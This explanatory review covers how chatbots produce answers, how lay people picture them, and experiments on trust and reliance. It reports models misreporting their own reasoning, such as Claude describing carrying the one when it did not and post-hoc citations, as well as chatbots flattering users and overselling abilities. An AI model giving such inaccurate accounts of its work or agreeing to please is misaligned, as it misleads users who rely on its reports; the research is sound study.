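# How lay people understand chatbot answers, and whether showing them the training data changes their reliance

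## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what it means to explain it or rely on it

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text how writing tends to continue. Most of their users are lay people, which here means people without training in machine learning. Lay people see their question and a fluent answer, but have to guess how the chatbot produced it.

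Researchers and developers have tried to replace the guess with an explanation. One proposal is to explain an answer by showing the user some of the human writing the model learned from, or at least saying what kind of writing it was. Whether this would work depends on how a model gets from its training text to an answer, and on what counts as success. A true explanation might not change how people use the answer, or might change it for the worse.

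### From training text to an answer

The question "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" has a settled answer, Austin, so it is convenient for tracing how a chatbot produces an answer.

The first stage is pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next token of existing text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for users, illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model fills such gaps almost at random. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions, so that better guesses become more likely. Training on a sentence about the capital of Texas, for example, makes the model slightly more likely to predict "Austin" in that context.

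Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text portion of Claude Opus 5's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens. The text came from public collections of web pages and code, pages gathered by Anthropic's crawler, licensed collections, physical texts the company acquired, and chats with users who allow this use. Other AI models wrote some of it, which complicates any plan to explain the model's answers by pointing to human writing.

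OpenAI tells users that its models do not keep copies of their training data or "copy and paste" from it. This is a fair description of how the models work, since they have no file of sentences to consult. But the same page lists removing duplicate content as a precaution that reduces the risk of repeating training data, so part of an answer can still match a training text word for word.

After pretraining alone, a model only continues text, and a plausible continuation of the Dallas question is another quiz question. Post-training teaches the model to answer. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good replies and on rewards, many of which derive from preference data (records of which replies people liked better). OpenAI says the purpose is to make the model safer and more usable. Post-training also determines much of an answer's style. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it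 attributed the model's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A long, complete-looking reply may therefore reflect trainers' preferences, even if a user takes it as a sign of careful research.

The user types a question after the model has been trained. The model computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. Because the choice of token is partly random, the same question can produce different answers.

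A model that produces text one word at a time can still combine facts instead of reciting remembered strings. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal activity of an earlier Claude model as it answered the Dallas question. They found a pattern that represented Dallas being in Texas, and then a separate one for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. The model had combined two facts, so no single training document need contain the question or its answer, and there may be no one document behind the word "Austin". Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, but the swap is good evidence that the answer depended on the intermediate step.

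Many chatbots can add a web search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a search may start automatically when a question would benefit from current information, or the user may start one. The system typically rewrites the question into one or more queries and sends them to a search provider. The model then uses the results to write its reply. This doesn't train the model on those pages, because its weights don't change. A question about yesterday's vote in the Texas legislature needs a search, but the Dallas question hardly does.

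Suppose the chatbot searches anyway, and replies that Austin is the capital of Texas, with a link to an encyclopedia page. Users easily run together three different bodies of text here:

- **Training data** taught the model to write "Austin" after such a question. None of it appears on the screen.
- **Retrieved text** is the encyclopedia page, which the system fetched moments ago. The same page may also be in the training data, but the link gives no indication either way.
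- **Composed text** is the reply itself. The model produced it token by token, and it may say more or less than the page does.

OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open them and check that they support the answer. Sometimes a chatbot mentions a source without providing it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that writes "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" without supplying the notice. The chatbot generates the words "official notice" just as it generates the rest of the sentence, and it can do so whether or not the system retrieved anything.

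### Justification and causal explanation

If you ask a chatbot why Austin is the answer, it will probably reply that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This reply is a justification, a reason to believe the answer. A causal explanation is an account of what made the model produce the answer. In the Dallas case, the justification and the causal explanation happen to match. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" only for the supporting details that a chatbot gives, and do not assume that these details describe how the model arrived at its answer.

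A chatbot's explanation of its answer can be sound without describing how it produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers had Claude add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and it gave the correct sum, 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school: six and nine make fifteen, write the five, carry the one. That method justifies the answer, and anyone can check it. But the researchers found that the model had combined two parallel computations, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. They found nothing that corresponded to carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training.

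Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible when people find it convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that fluent, persuasive text can be plausible without being faithful. Many chatbots also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that these steps can be a valid way to reach the solution without being the way the model reached it. Sometimes the written reasoning does match what the model did, but a reader who has only the text cannot tell when. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found the intermediate step that its written reasoning described. When it was given the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation that the text described.

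Citations have the same weakness. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a chatbot that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document containing that answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from its training and attached a document that matched. The user sees the same answer and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization, and estimated that it accounted for up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiment.

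Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model with better controls. In one trial, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still available. Citations moved to the passage with the planted words for between 9 and 15 per cent of cited claims across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3 per cent in a fourth set built from web pages. These rates are well below the original test's 57 per cent. The difference may be partly because the models differed and partly because Khan and Bhuyan scored every answer, whereas the original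 test kept only those in which the planted words reappeared. Three related models, which had been further trained with rewards for correct answers, did not cite more faithfully.

A justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. Someone who wants to know whether Austin is the capital can check the encyclopedia page. A causal explanation is useful for other reasons. It might show that the model learned a claim from one much-repeated joke, or that a whole class of its answers is based on thin material. Training-data attribution, the family of methods that link a model's output to particular items in its training data, provides a causal explanation when it succeeds. That doesn't make the answer true. If a model repeats a common mistake, the text it learned the mistake from explains the answer without justifying it.

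### Trust, reliance and how to score them

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is distinct from reliance, which is what the person does. The review describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

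Trust affects whether people rely on a chatbot, but it doesn't decide the matter alone. A person may distrust a chatbot and still accept its answer because a deadline is close. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the other influences on reliance. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe what people do to measure reliance.

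Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance requires avoiding both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, adopts a definition based on people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

An invented example shows why the distinctions matter. A user faces ten yes-or-no questions and sees a chatbot's answer to each, seven right and three wrong. A second user, identical to the first, sees the same answers with an explanation.

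| Questions | Chatbot's answer | User without explanations | User with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | accepts | accepts |
| 6 and 7 | right | rejects | accepts |
| 8 | wrong | accepts | accepts |
| 9 | wrong | rejects | accepts |
| 10 | wrong | rejects | rejects |

Because the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. The scores are listed below, along with a trust rating from a questionnaire.

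| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Agreement with the chatbot | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct final answers | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The second user trusts the chatbot more and gets more questions right, but the explanations have also doubled the number of chatbot errors the user accepts. A company that measured only trust and correct answers would call the explanations a success. If question 9 was about a drug dose, getting it wrong matters more than getting questions 6 and 7 right.

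The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the chatbot is right. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the user accepts and *c* the share of wrong answers that the user rejects. The user's accuracy is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. In the example, the explanations raise *a* from 5/7 to 1 and lower *c* from 2/3 to 1/3, so accuracy changes by (2/7)*p* − (1/3)(1 − *p*). Accuracy therefore rises only if *p* exceeds 7/13, or about 54 per cent. If the chatbot had been right half the time, the same explanations would have produced a small loss for the same user. Total accuracy thus reflects both the effect of the explanations and the quality of the answers the experimenter chose. Agreement alone is a worse measure, because it rises whenever the user accepts an answer, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues record agreement and accuracy separately, and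 compare right and wrong answers.

Even the full table doesn't show whether the chatbot changed the user's mind. If the first user already believed the wrong answer to question 8, accepting it counts as over-reliance, although the chatbot may not have influenced them. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants answer on their own first, then see the advice and revise. The experimenter can then count how often people gave up a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. But people who have just committed to an answer differ from ordinary chatbot users, who ask because they don't have one.

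Real results can show a milder version of the pattern in the invented ones. In an experiment on AI advice, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

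Understanding is a separate outcome from trust and accuracy. A person may learn that a chatbot predicts tokens and may not have searched for anything, but this is true of all ten answers, so it doesn't help them pick out the three wrong ones. A link to a good page can let someone correct an answer but teach them nothing about the model and lower their trust in it. Because an explanation can raise trust, understanding or accuracy without raising the other two, the question for any explanation, including one drawn from training data, is which of the three it changes and whether it helps people catch more errors.

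## Surveys and interviews on how people think chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. The most common reply was that it looks up the answer. The pollsters weighted the sample to represent the country, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. About 30 per cent of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42 per cent had never used one. Searchlight released the full dataset, which the education researcher Punya Mishra analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). The table gives the shares he reports and shows how accurate each answer is for a chatbot that relies on its training alone and for one that also searches the web.

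| Answer offered | Share of adults | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Wrong | Partly right: it finds pages, then composes a reply |
| Guesses which words come next from learned patterns | 28% | Right but incomplete | Right but incomplete |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Wrong | Wrong |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% | Wrong | Wrong |

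Mishra counts only the next-word answer as correct, so 72 per cent of adults fail. This is too generous to that answer, "Guessing what words should come next", which leaves out post-training. It is also too strict, because a respondent who knew about post-training had no way to show it. A comprehension check in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) frames the choice the same way as Searchlight, offering next-word prediction, copying, search engines and a set of strict rules.

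Some people who chose the database answer may have been partly right. ChatGPT could already search the web by itself in August 2025, and according to Search Engine Journal, six in ten US adults now say they read AI summaries in search results. Someone thinking of those summaries would be right that the system looked something up, but wrong that it found an "exact answer", since the model still writes the reply. The poll doesn't distinguish people who were thinking of web search from people who imagine a store of finished answers.

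A second question, about how AI learns to write, has a similar flaw. Thirty-nine per cent chose reading "huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles", which Mishra counts as the correct answer. Another 33 per cent thought programmers had written down rules, and 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is exaggerated but partly right, because people do write example replies for post-training.

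Some of the poll's findings still hold. The 27 per cent who chose a script or a hidden human were wrong about either kind of chatbot. Regular users also did no better than everyone else, with 27 per cent choosing next-word guessing and 44 per cent choosing the database. If these are the 30 per cent who use chatbots at least sometimes, there were about 690 of them, and the margin of error for that group is closer to six points. The poll could have missed a small difference, but there is no sign that using a chatbot teaches people how it works. It is harder to tell how firmly people held these beliefs, because the four shares add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for "don't know", and blind guessing would have given each answer 25 per cent.

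The poll also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. Of the respondents, 51 per cent knew that it means making things up, while 21 per cent thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but people can know this without knowing the word for it. In a poll that Fortune (2024) reported, only 8 per cent of Americans thought chatbot results were always or often based on factual information.

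### What people say without a list of options

Answers to open questions vary more. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked US adults to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and told them that accuracy was not the point. It collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent). Another 5 per cent chose a library or encyclopedia. One respondent described data tagged with keywords, so that using a keyword pulls up everything with that tag.

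Search engines and libraries together make up 14 per cent, far below Searchlight's 45 per cent for the database. The two results don't conflict, because one measures metaphors for AI and the other measures beliefs about chatbots. Many respondents who gave metaphors may not have had chatbots in mind. When Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology AI first brought to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

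*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) asked 19 chatbot users in interviews to draw how the system turns a message into a reply. Eight described what the paper calls a "super searcher", which breaks the message into keywords, searches the internet or a database, and combines what it finds. One of the eight assumed that humans helped to produce the replies. Four others had only a vague picture, and one of them called the process "some kinds of magic". Six described a single trained model that generates the reply word by word. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did three people who gave one of the other accounts.

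People can also hold two accounts of how chatbots work at once. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) watched 16 regular users carry out search tasks with prototype chatbots. One participant had heard that the system calculates the probability of the next word from its training data, but then explained that it takes the question, finds matching resources in "this database" and tries to assemble a response. The prototypes did search the web, so the second account was partly right. But participants talked about databases most often when discussing a particular answer rather than chatbots in general, and few could use their general knowledge to explain that answer. Most participants were designers or computer scientists, and on average they rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10. Someone like this could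 pick the "correct" option in the Searchlight poll and still treat a chatbot's answer as something fetched from a file.

Other interviews found similar mixtures of ideas. In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), several people described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data, and they gave similar accounts even though they rated their own knowledge differently. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that people reasoned about a chatbot as if it had a mind while accepting that it was statistical.

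Researchers call these informal ideas folk theories. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study where lay people get them. Participants formed them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from the chatbot's behaviour, and making analogies with familiar objects. These are reasonable ways to learn about an unfamiliar device, but they can mislead. For example, the word "learning" could easily suggest that a chatbot learns from each conversation as it goes along.

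### Six misconceptions and a proposed replacement

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin includes that idea about learning from conversations in a list of common errors. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that each error comes from treating a real feature of the technology as a complete account of it. Scientists, journalists and publishers make these errors as well as lay people.

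| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Pretraining teaches next-token prediction | Post-training, and products that give the model tools |
| They produce the average of the internet | They learn patterns from a huge body of text | They also learn rare patterns; blandness often comes from product settings |
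| They just memorise their training data | They repeat some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many texts |
| They learn from my chats and remember me, or they remember nothing | Ordinary use doesn't change the weights | The current conversation, and any records the product keeps |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some filters do sit outside the model | Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
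| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well without human-like minds | Skill at a task is not proof of beliefs or intentions, and lacking a body is not proof of incompetence |

In place of these, Lin offers a minimal model built on four distinctions:

- The pretraining task is different from the finished product, which may include post-training, search and other tools.
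- The range of replies a model could give is different from the one reply a user happens to see.
- Information can be in the model's weights, in the text of the current conversation, or in outside storage such as a user profile.
- Competence at a task is different from agency, meaning having beliefs and intentions of one's own.

The third distinction is probably the most useful to an ordinary user. If a chatbot greets someone by name, the name may appear earlier in the conversation, or the product may have stored it and inserted it into the prompt. Neither requires changing the weights. The first distinction helps explain why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids some political topics. Lin explains that filters in the official app cause part of this behaviour and post-training causes the rest, so removing the filters would not uncover a neutral model.

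Lin's list is an argument, and the paper states that it isn't based on data. The technical literature Lin cites is good evidence that the six claims are incomplete, but it doesn't show how many people believe them. For that, Lin relies on others' user studies, including focus groups by Li and colleagues and a 2025 study by Brachman and colleagues, which Lin cites as showing that users confuse generation with search. Lin also claims, less convincingly, to find the misconceptions in publishers' AI policies. The academic publisher SAGE warns that a model could reproduce chunks of existing text without citation. Lin objects that this warning encourages people to see the model as a lookup table, but the warning is true, and Lin agrees that models sometimes reproduce text this way. The sixth entry rests partly on the view that current models lack consciousness and human-like understanding, which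 is as much a philosophical dispute as a technical one.

### Why a short accurate account is hard to give

The first misconception on Lin's list, that chatbots "just" predict tokens, is almost the answer that Mishra counts as correct. Both can be right, since every reply does involve predicting tokens and the error is in the word "just". The sources disagree more about the label "stochastic parrot". Lin lists it as a misconception, while *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* uses it for the most accurate of its three accounts.

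A one-sentence description of how a chatbot works can cover perhaps one stage of the process, and people then apply it to the others. *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), from the polling company Morning Consult, defines language models as systems that use "massive databases of existing information to predict and create content". A Pew text republished as America's Newspapers' *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources* explains that the programs work by "reviewing large amounts of information". A reader could easily assume that the review happens after the user asks a question. Nobody has shown that sentences like these led people to think of chatbots as databases, but they do nothing to prevent it.

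The right description of how a chatbot works also depends on the product and the question. Lin cites a test in which adding web search improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent, so users need to know whether the chatbot searched the web to judge what errors to expect. Each of four common descriptions helps users anticipate some errors but misleads them about others.

**Autocomplete.** One of Degachi and colleagues' participants explained chatbots to friends as an extreme version of the word suggestions on a phone. This comparison correctly leads people to expect that false sentences will read as smoothly as true ones, and that a chatbot may supply a plausible name or date when it has no good basis for one. But it also suggests that a chatbot can produce only familiar phrases, which would lead people to reject good answers to hard questions. As a researcher quoted in Popular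 Science's *The logic behind AI chatbots like ChatGPT is surprisingly basic* points out, predicting text well takes sophisticated knowledge of language and the world. Tools can extend a chatbot's abilities further. Lin describes a system that gave an older OpenAI model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Comparing a chatbot to a search engine is useful when the chatbot has searched, because a bad or outdated page can lead to a bad answer. The comparison is misleading when there is nothing to find. A search engine then returns poor results or none, which the user can see, but a chatbot may still write a confident answer. The comparison also implies that an answer must have come from the page it cites, which is not always true.

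People who think of a chatbot as a parrot, which repeats what it has heard, will correctly expect it to pass on popular myths and reproduce some passages word for word. They won't expect it to invent things. In the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited cases that a chatbot had made up, and a parrot could not have made that mistake because there was nothing to repeat. The original phrase, "stochastic parrot", is more accurate because "stochastic" means partly random and the researchers who coined the phrase meant a system that stitches language together, but people tend to forget that part.

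**Thinking assistant.** Someone who pictures a chatbot as a thinking assistant would rightly expect a vague request to get a poor reply, and the chatbot to agree too readily, as an eager junior employee might. Several of Degachi and colleagues' participants said that chatbots want to please and oversell their abilities, and three knew that leading questions make agreement more likely. But the picture wrongly suggests that a chatbot knows when it is unsure, remembers last week's conversation and can report how it reached an answer. People can also mistake a friendly manner for accuracy. One student in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* compared generative AI to a helpful friend "because it gives friendly and accurate answers".

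None of the four lets a user identify which particular answers are wrong. The most practical may be that of a participant who called chatbots entry-level assistants and added, "I have to double-check everything". It explains the mechanism poorly, but a person who acted on it would catch more errors than someone who could explain token prediction and never checked.

### Whether a wrong belief changes what people do

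Mishra argues that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it too much. The business school professor Ethan Mollick makes a similar claim in a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, saying that users expect a chatbot connected to documents to work like a search engine and so won't check what it tells them. Both claims are plausible, but neither writer offers a test. The 8 per cent in the Fortune poll is a reason to doubt them, since many people seem to believe that chatbots look answers up in a database and still have little trust in them. But the questions about database lookup and trust come from different polls, so we can't tell whether the people who hold that belief are the ones who trust chatbots more.

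The interviews give weak, mixed evidence on whether people's understanding of a chatbot affects how much they trust it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then draw where their data went. Participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT, which used Expedia for the booking, and trusted that arrangement more. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the simpler picture, but different companies run the two products, so feelings about Google could explain the result equally well. Degachi and colleagues found that people worried about errors and spent time checking answers whether their understanding was good or poor.

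In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, beliefs about training seemed to affect how people thought about privacy. Some participants believed that their messages were used only to rate the chatbot's replies, and they found it hard to imagine how personal details could resurface in someone else's conversation. Yet when the interviewers explained to 16 participants that models can memorise and repeat training data, most remained unconcerned. Four became more worried, and three said they might change what they shared, though this was a stated intention rather than observed behaviour.

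*Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) recorded people's beliefs about a dialogue system before and after they used it, and found that those beliefs had a significant effect on how they interacted with it. The system helped users complete set tasks, however, so the finding may not apply to how well people catch false answers from a general chatbot.

Connecting belief with over-reliance would require recording what people think a chatbot does and then seeing which right and wrong answers the same people accept. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because people who describe next-word prediction tend to have technical backgrounds, which alone may make them better at spotting errors. Separating the effect of belief from that of background requires an experiment that explains how chatbots work to a randomly chosen group of people and not to the rest.

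## Experiments that tell people how a language model works

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that teaching people how AI systems work, and what their limits are, would help them decide when to rely on an answer. Most experiments on this question ask people only to rate the technology, which measures trust but not reliance.

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) measured trust in one experiment and reliance in another experiment nine months later (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*).

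### A short video about next-word prediction

Chen and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long. All three had the same narrator and included a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text, but the main content differed:

- The machine video explained next-word prediction with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might continue with "beach" or "mountains".
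- The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips, such as asking specific questions.
- The companion video presented language models as social partners, and compared using one to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

The machine video is accurate in what it covers, but it leaves out post-training, web search, and the fact that a chatbot can produce false statements. Viewers had to infer that a probable sentence may be untrue.

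The first experiment, in November 2024, involved 470 US adults who had no background in computing and at most basic knowledge of AI, although 94 per cent had a university degree. Each watched one of the videos or no video, then rated how far language models have 40 mental states and abilities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

The machine group also answered four comprehension questions, which covered how language models generate text, the name of the mechanism that handles context ("attention"), how models select the next word, and whether they need a lot of data. No other group took this test, so even perfect scores wouldn't show how much the video taught people. Some viewers may have known the answers already, and a person can remember the word "attention" without understanding what it refers to.

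The table shows the ratings from this experiment alongside the main behavioural result of the second experiment. The ratings come from the first write-up of this experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues.

| Video | Average mental capacity rating, 1 to 7 (first experiment) | Agreement with the chatbot's answers (second experiment) |
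|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 75.8% |
| Machine | 2.80 | 75.1% |
| Tool | 2.90 | 74.4% |
| Companion | 3.37 | 76.6% |

Only the companion video changed how people described language models. Its effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again in the second experiment. The machine video made almost no difference, perhaps partly because ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, averaging 1.62 out of 7 outside the companion group. Ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, averaged 4.47 and could have fallen, but there was no sign that the machine video lowered them.

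There was also no sign that the machine video lowered trust. When asked how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the results from LLMs", viewers of the tool video averaged 4.77 out of 7 and viewers of the companion video 4.31. The machine group and the group without a video fell in between. Compared with people who saw no video, the machine group felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), even though their video contained no practical tips.

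Watching any of the three videos also made people more confident in their ratings of mental capacities, but the ratings themselves hardly changed across all three combined. A general explanation can evidently make people surer of their view of a chatbot without changing it, which is a bad result if the view is wrong.

### What viewers did with wrong answers

For the second experiment, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 new participants who used language models no more than about twice a week. Some participants watched a video first, and then all of them got eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question appeared with a prewritten response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The task came from an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues.

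Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the responses, split equally between right and wrong answers, also contradicted themselves. One response correctly stated at first that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. It then stated that the government had banned all diving there, and finally that licensed companies run dives.

Participants chose Theta's answer about 75 per cent of the time, and which video they had watched made no significant difference. They accepted roughly 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 71 per cent of the right ones, a gap that could be due to chance. As a result, they got about 45 per cent of the questions right, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that many people started with mistaken intuitions about these topics, which some of Theta's wrong answers would have confirmed.

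The machine video did have one effect on behaviour, as it seems to have made people react more strongly to contradictions without making them doubt Theta in general. People in the machine group accepted 87 per cent of consistent responses and 57 per cent of self-contradictory ones, compared with 85 and 62 per cent across all groups.

This extra caution could not have helped them much in the experiment. Half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so someone who rejected them all would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy was about 45 per cent for both consistent and contradictory responses. The main analysis also doesn't estimate whether a video affected reliance on right answers differently from reliance on wrong ones. The result is therefore evidence that the machine video made people warier of contradictory responses, but not that it helped them catch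 errors.

The caution may be more useful outside the laboratory, where a person who notices a contradiction can look the matter up. A contradiction shows that at least one statement in a reply is false. Participants spent longer on contradictory responses than on others (77 seconds compared with 57) and were twice as likely to write a follow-up question. But the survey only collected these questions and did not answer them, so participants had no way to resolve their doubts.

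In the experiment, people who attributed more cognitive abilities to language models also agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 18 per cent higher odds of agreement, while beliefs about emotional capacities did not predict agreement. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already liked chatbots might both rate them highly and accept their answers. Even if it is causal, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point in the first experiment, which would increase agreement by one or two percentage points. The second experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small.

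Using Theta may itself have changed what people believed. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities before the questions gave an average of 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. The tool group showed a similar drop. Reading eight responses, half of which contradicted themselves, apparently undid part of the companion video's effect.

### Ten answers instead of one

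People can also learn about a language model by seeing what it does. A chatbot can produce different replies to the same question, but it normally shows only one. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) expected that showing ten replies at once would reveal this randomness and make the model seem less like a knowledgeable person.

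The researchers recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students and many of them in computer science, so few were lay people in the sense used here. Each participant received one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to balance work and life. They first answered it on their own, then again in each of three conditions: with one reply from OpenAI's GPT-4, with ten replies, and with ten replies in which matching colours marked similar sentences. The colours were meant to make the replies easier to compare. After each condition, participants filled in standard questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the system seemed.

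None of the three measures differed significantly between conditions, but with so few participants this is weak evidence that the display has no effect. A simple comparison of two conditions with 19 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and would usually miss much smaller ones. Swoopes and colleagues also found a few differences between the four question types, but only four or five people answered each question, and they treat these results as possibly faulty.

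The interviews are more informative, because participants drew opposite conclusions from the same display. One person who saw conflicting solutions to the logic puzzle decided the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought the varied replies about the lightbulb showed how much the model knew. Two said variety made the model seem more human, since a person asked the same question ten times would also vary their answer.

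When the replies agreed, some people trusted them more. One participant with the Jupiter question thought the consistency meant the model might be "drawing from a reliable source or database". The display had led this person towards the database theory it was supposed to weaken. Another said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer was always the same.

The logic puzzle shows why it is risky to trust an answer because several replies agree on it. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The task is to say who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Of the ten replies that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight name Keira first and only two start with Clarissa, so a user who followed the majority would have got it wrong. Current models would probably solve this puzzle every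 time, but any model can repeat a mistake it has learned well. The study recorded what people thought of the replies but did not measure whether their own answers improved.

### Describing the machine in human terms

Many critics of AI coverage object that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing such phrases changes readers' views.

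The researchers took excerpts from three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They edited each set into two reading packets of seven to eight pages, one that used human terms and one that avoided them. For example, where the first version states that nobody fully understands "how they [the models] think and make the decisions they do", the second has "the mechanisms behind them". The factual content did not change, so both groups of readers learned the same amount about how the systems work.

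Hou and colleagues excluded people who did poorly on a reading test, which left 815 US participants, 718 of whom read one of these four packets. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI and society, such as who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. None of the questions measured whether people would accept a chatbot's answer.

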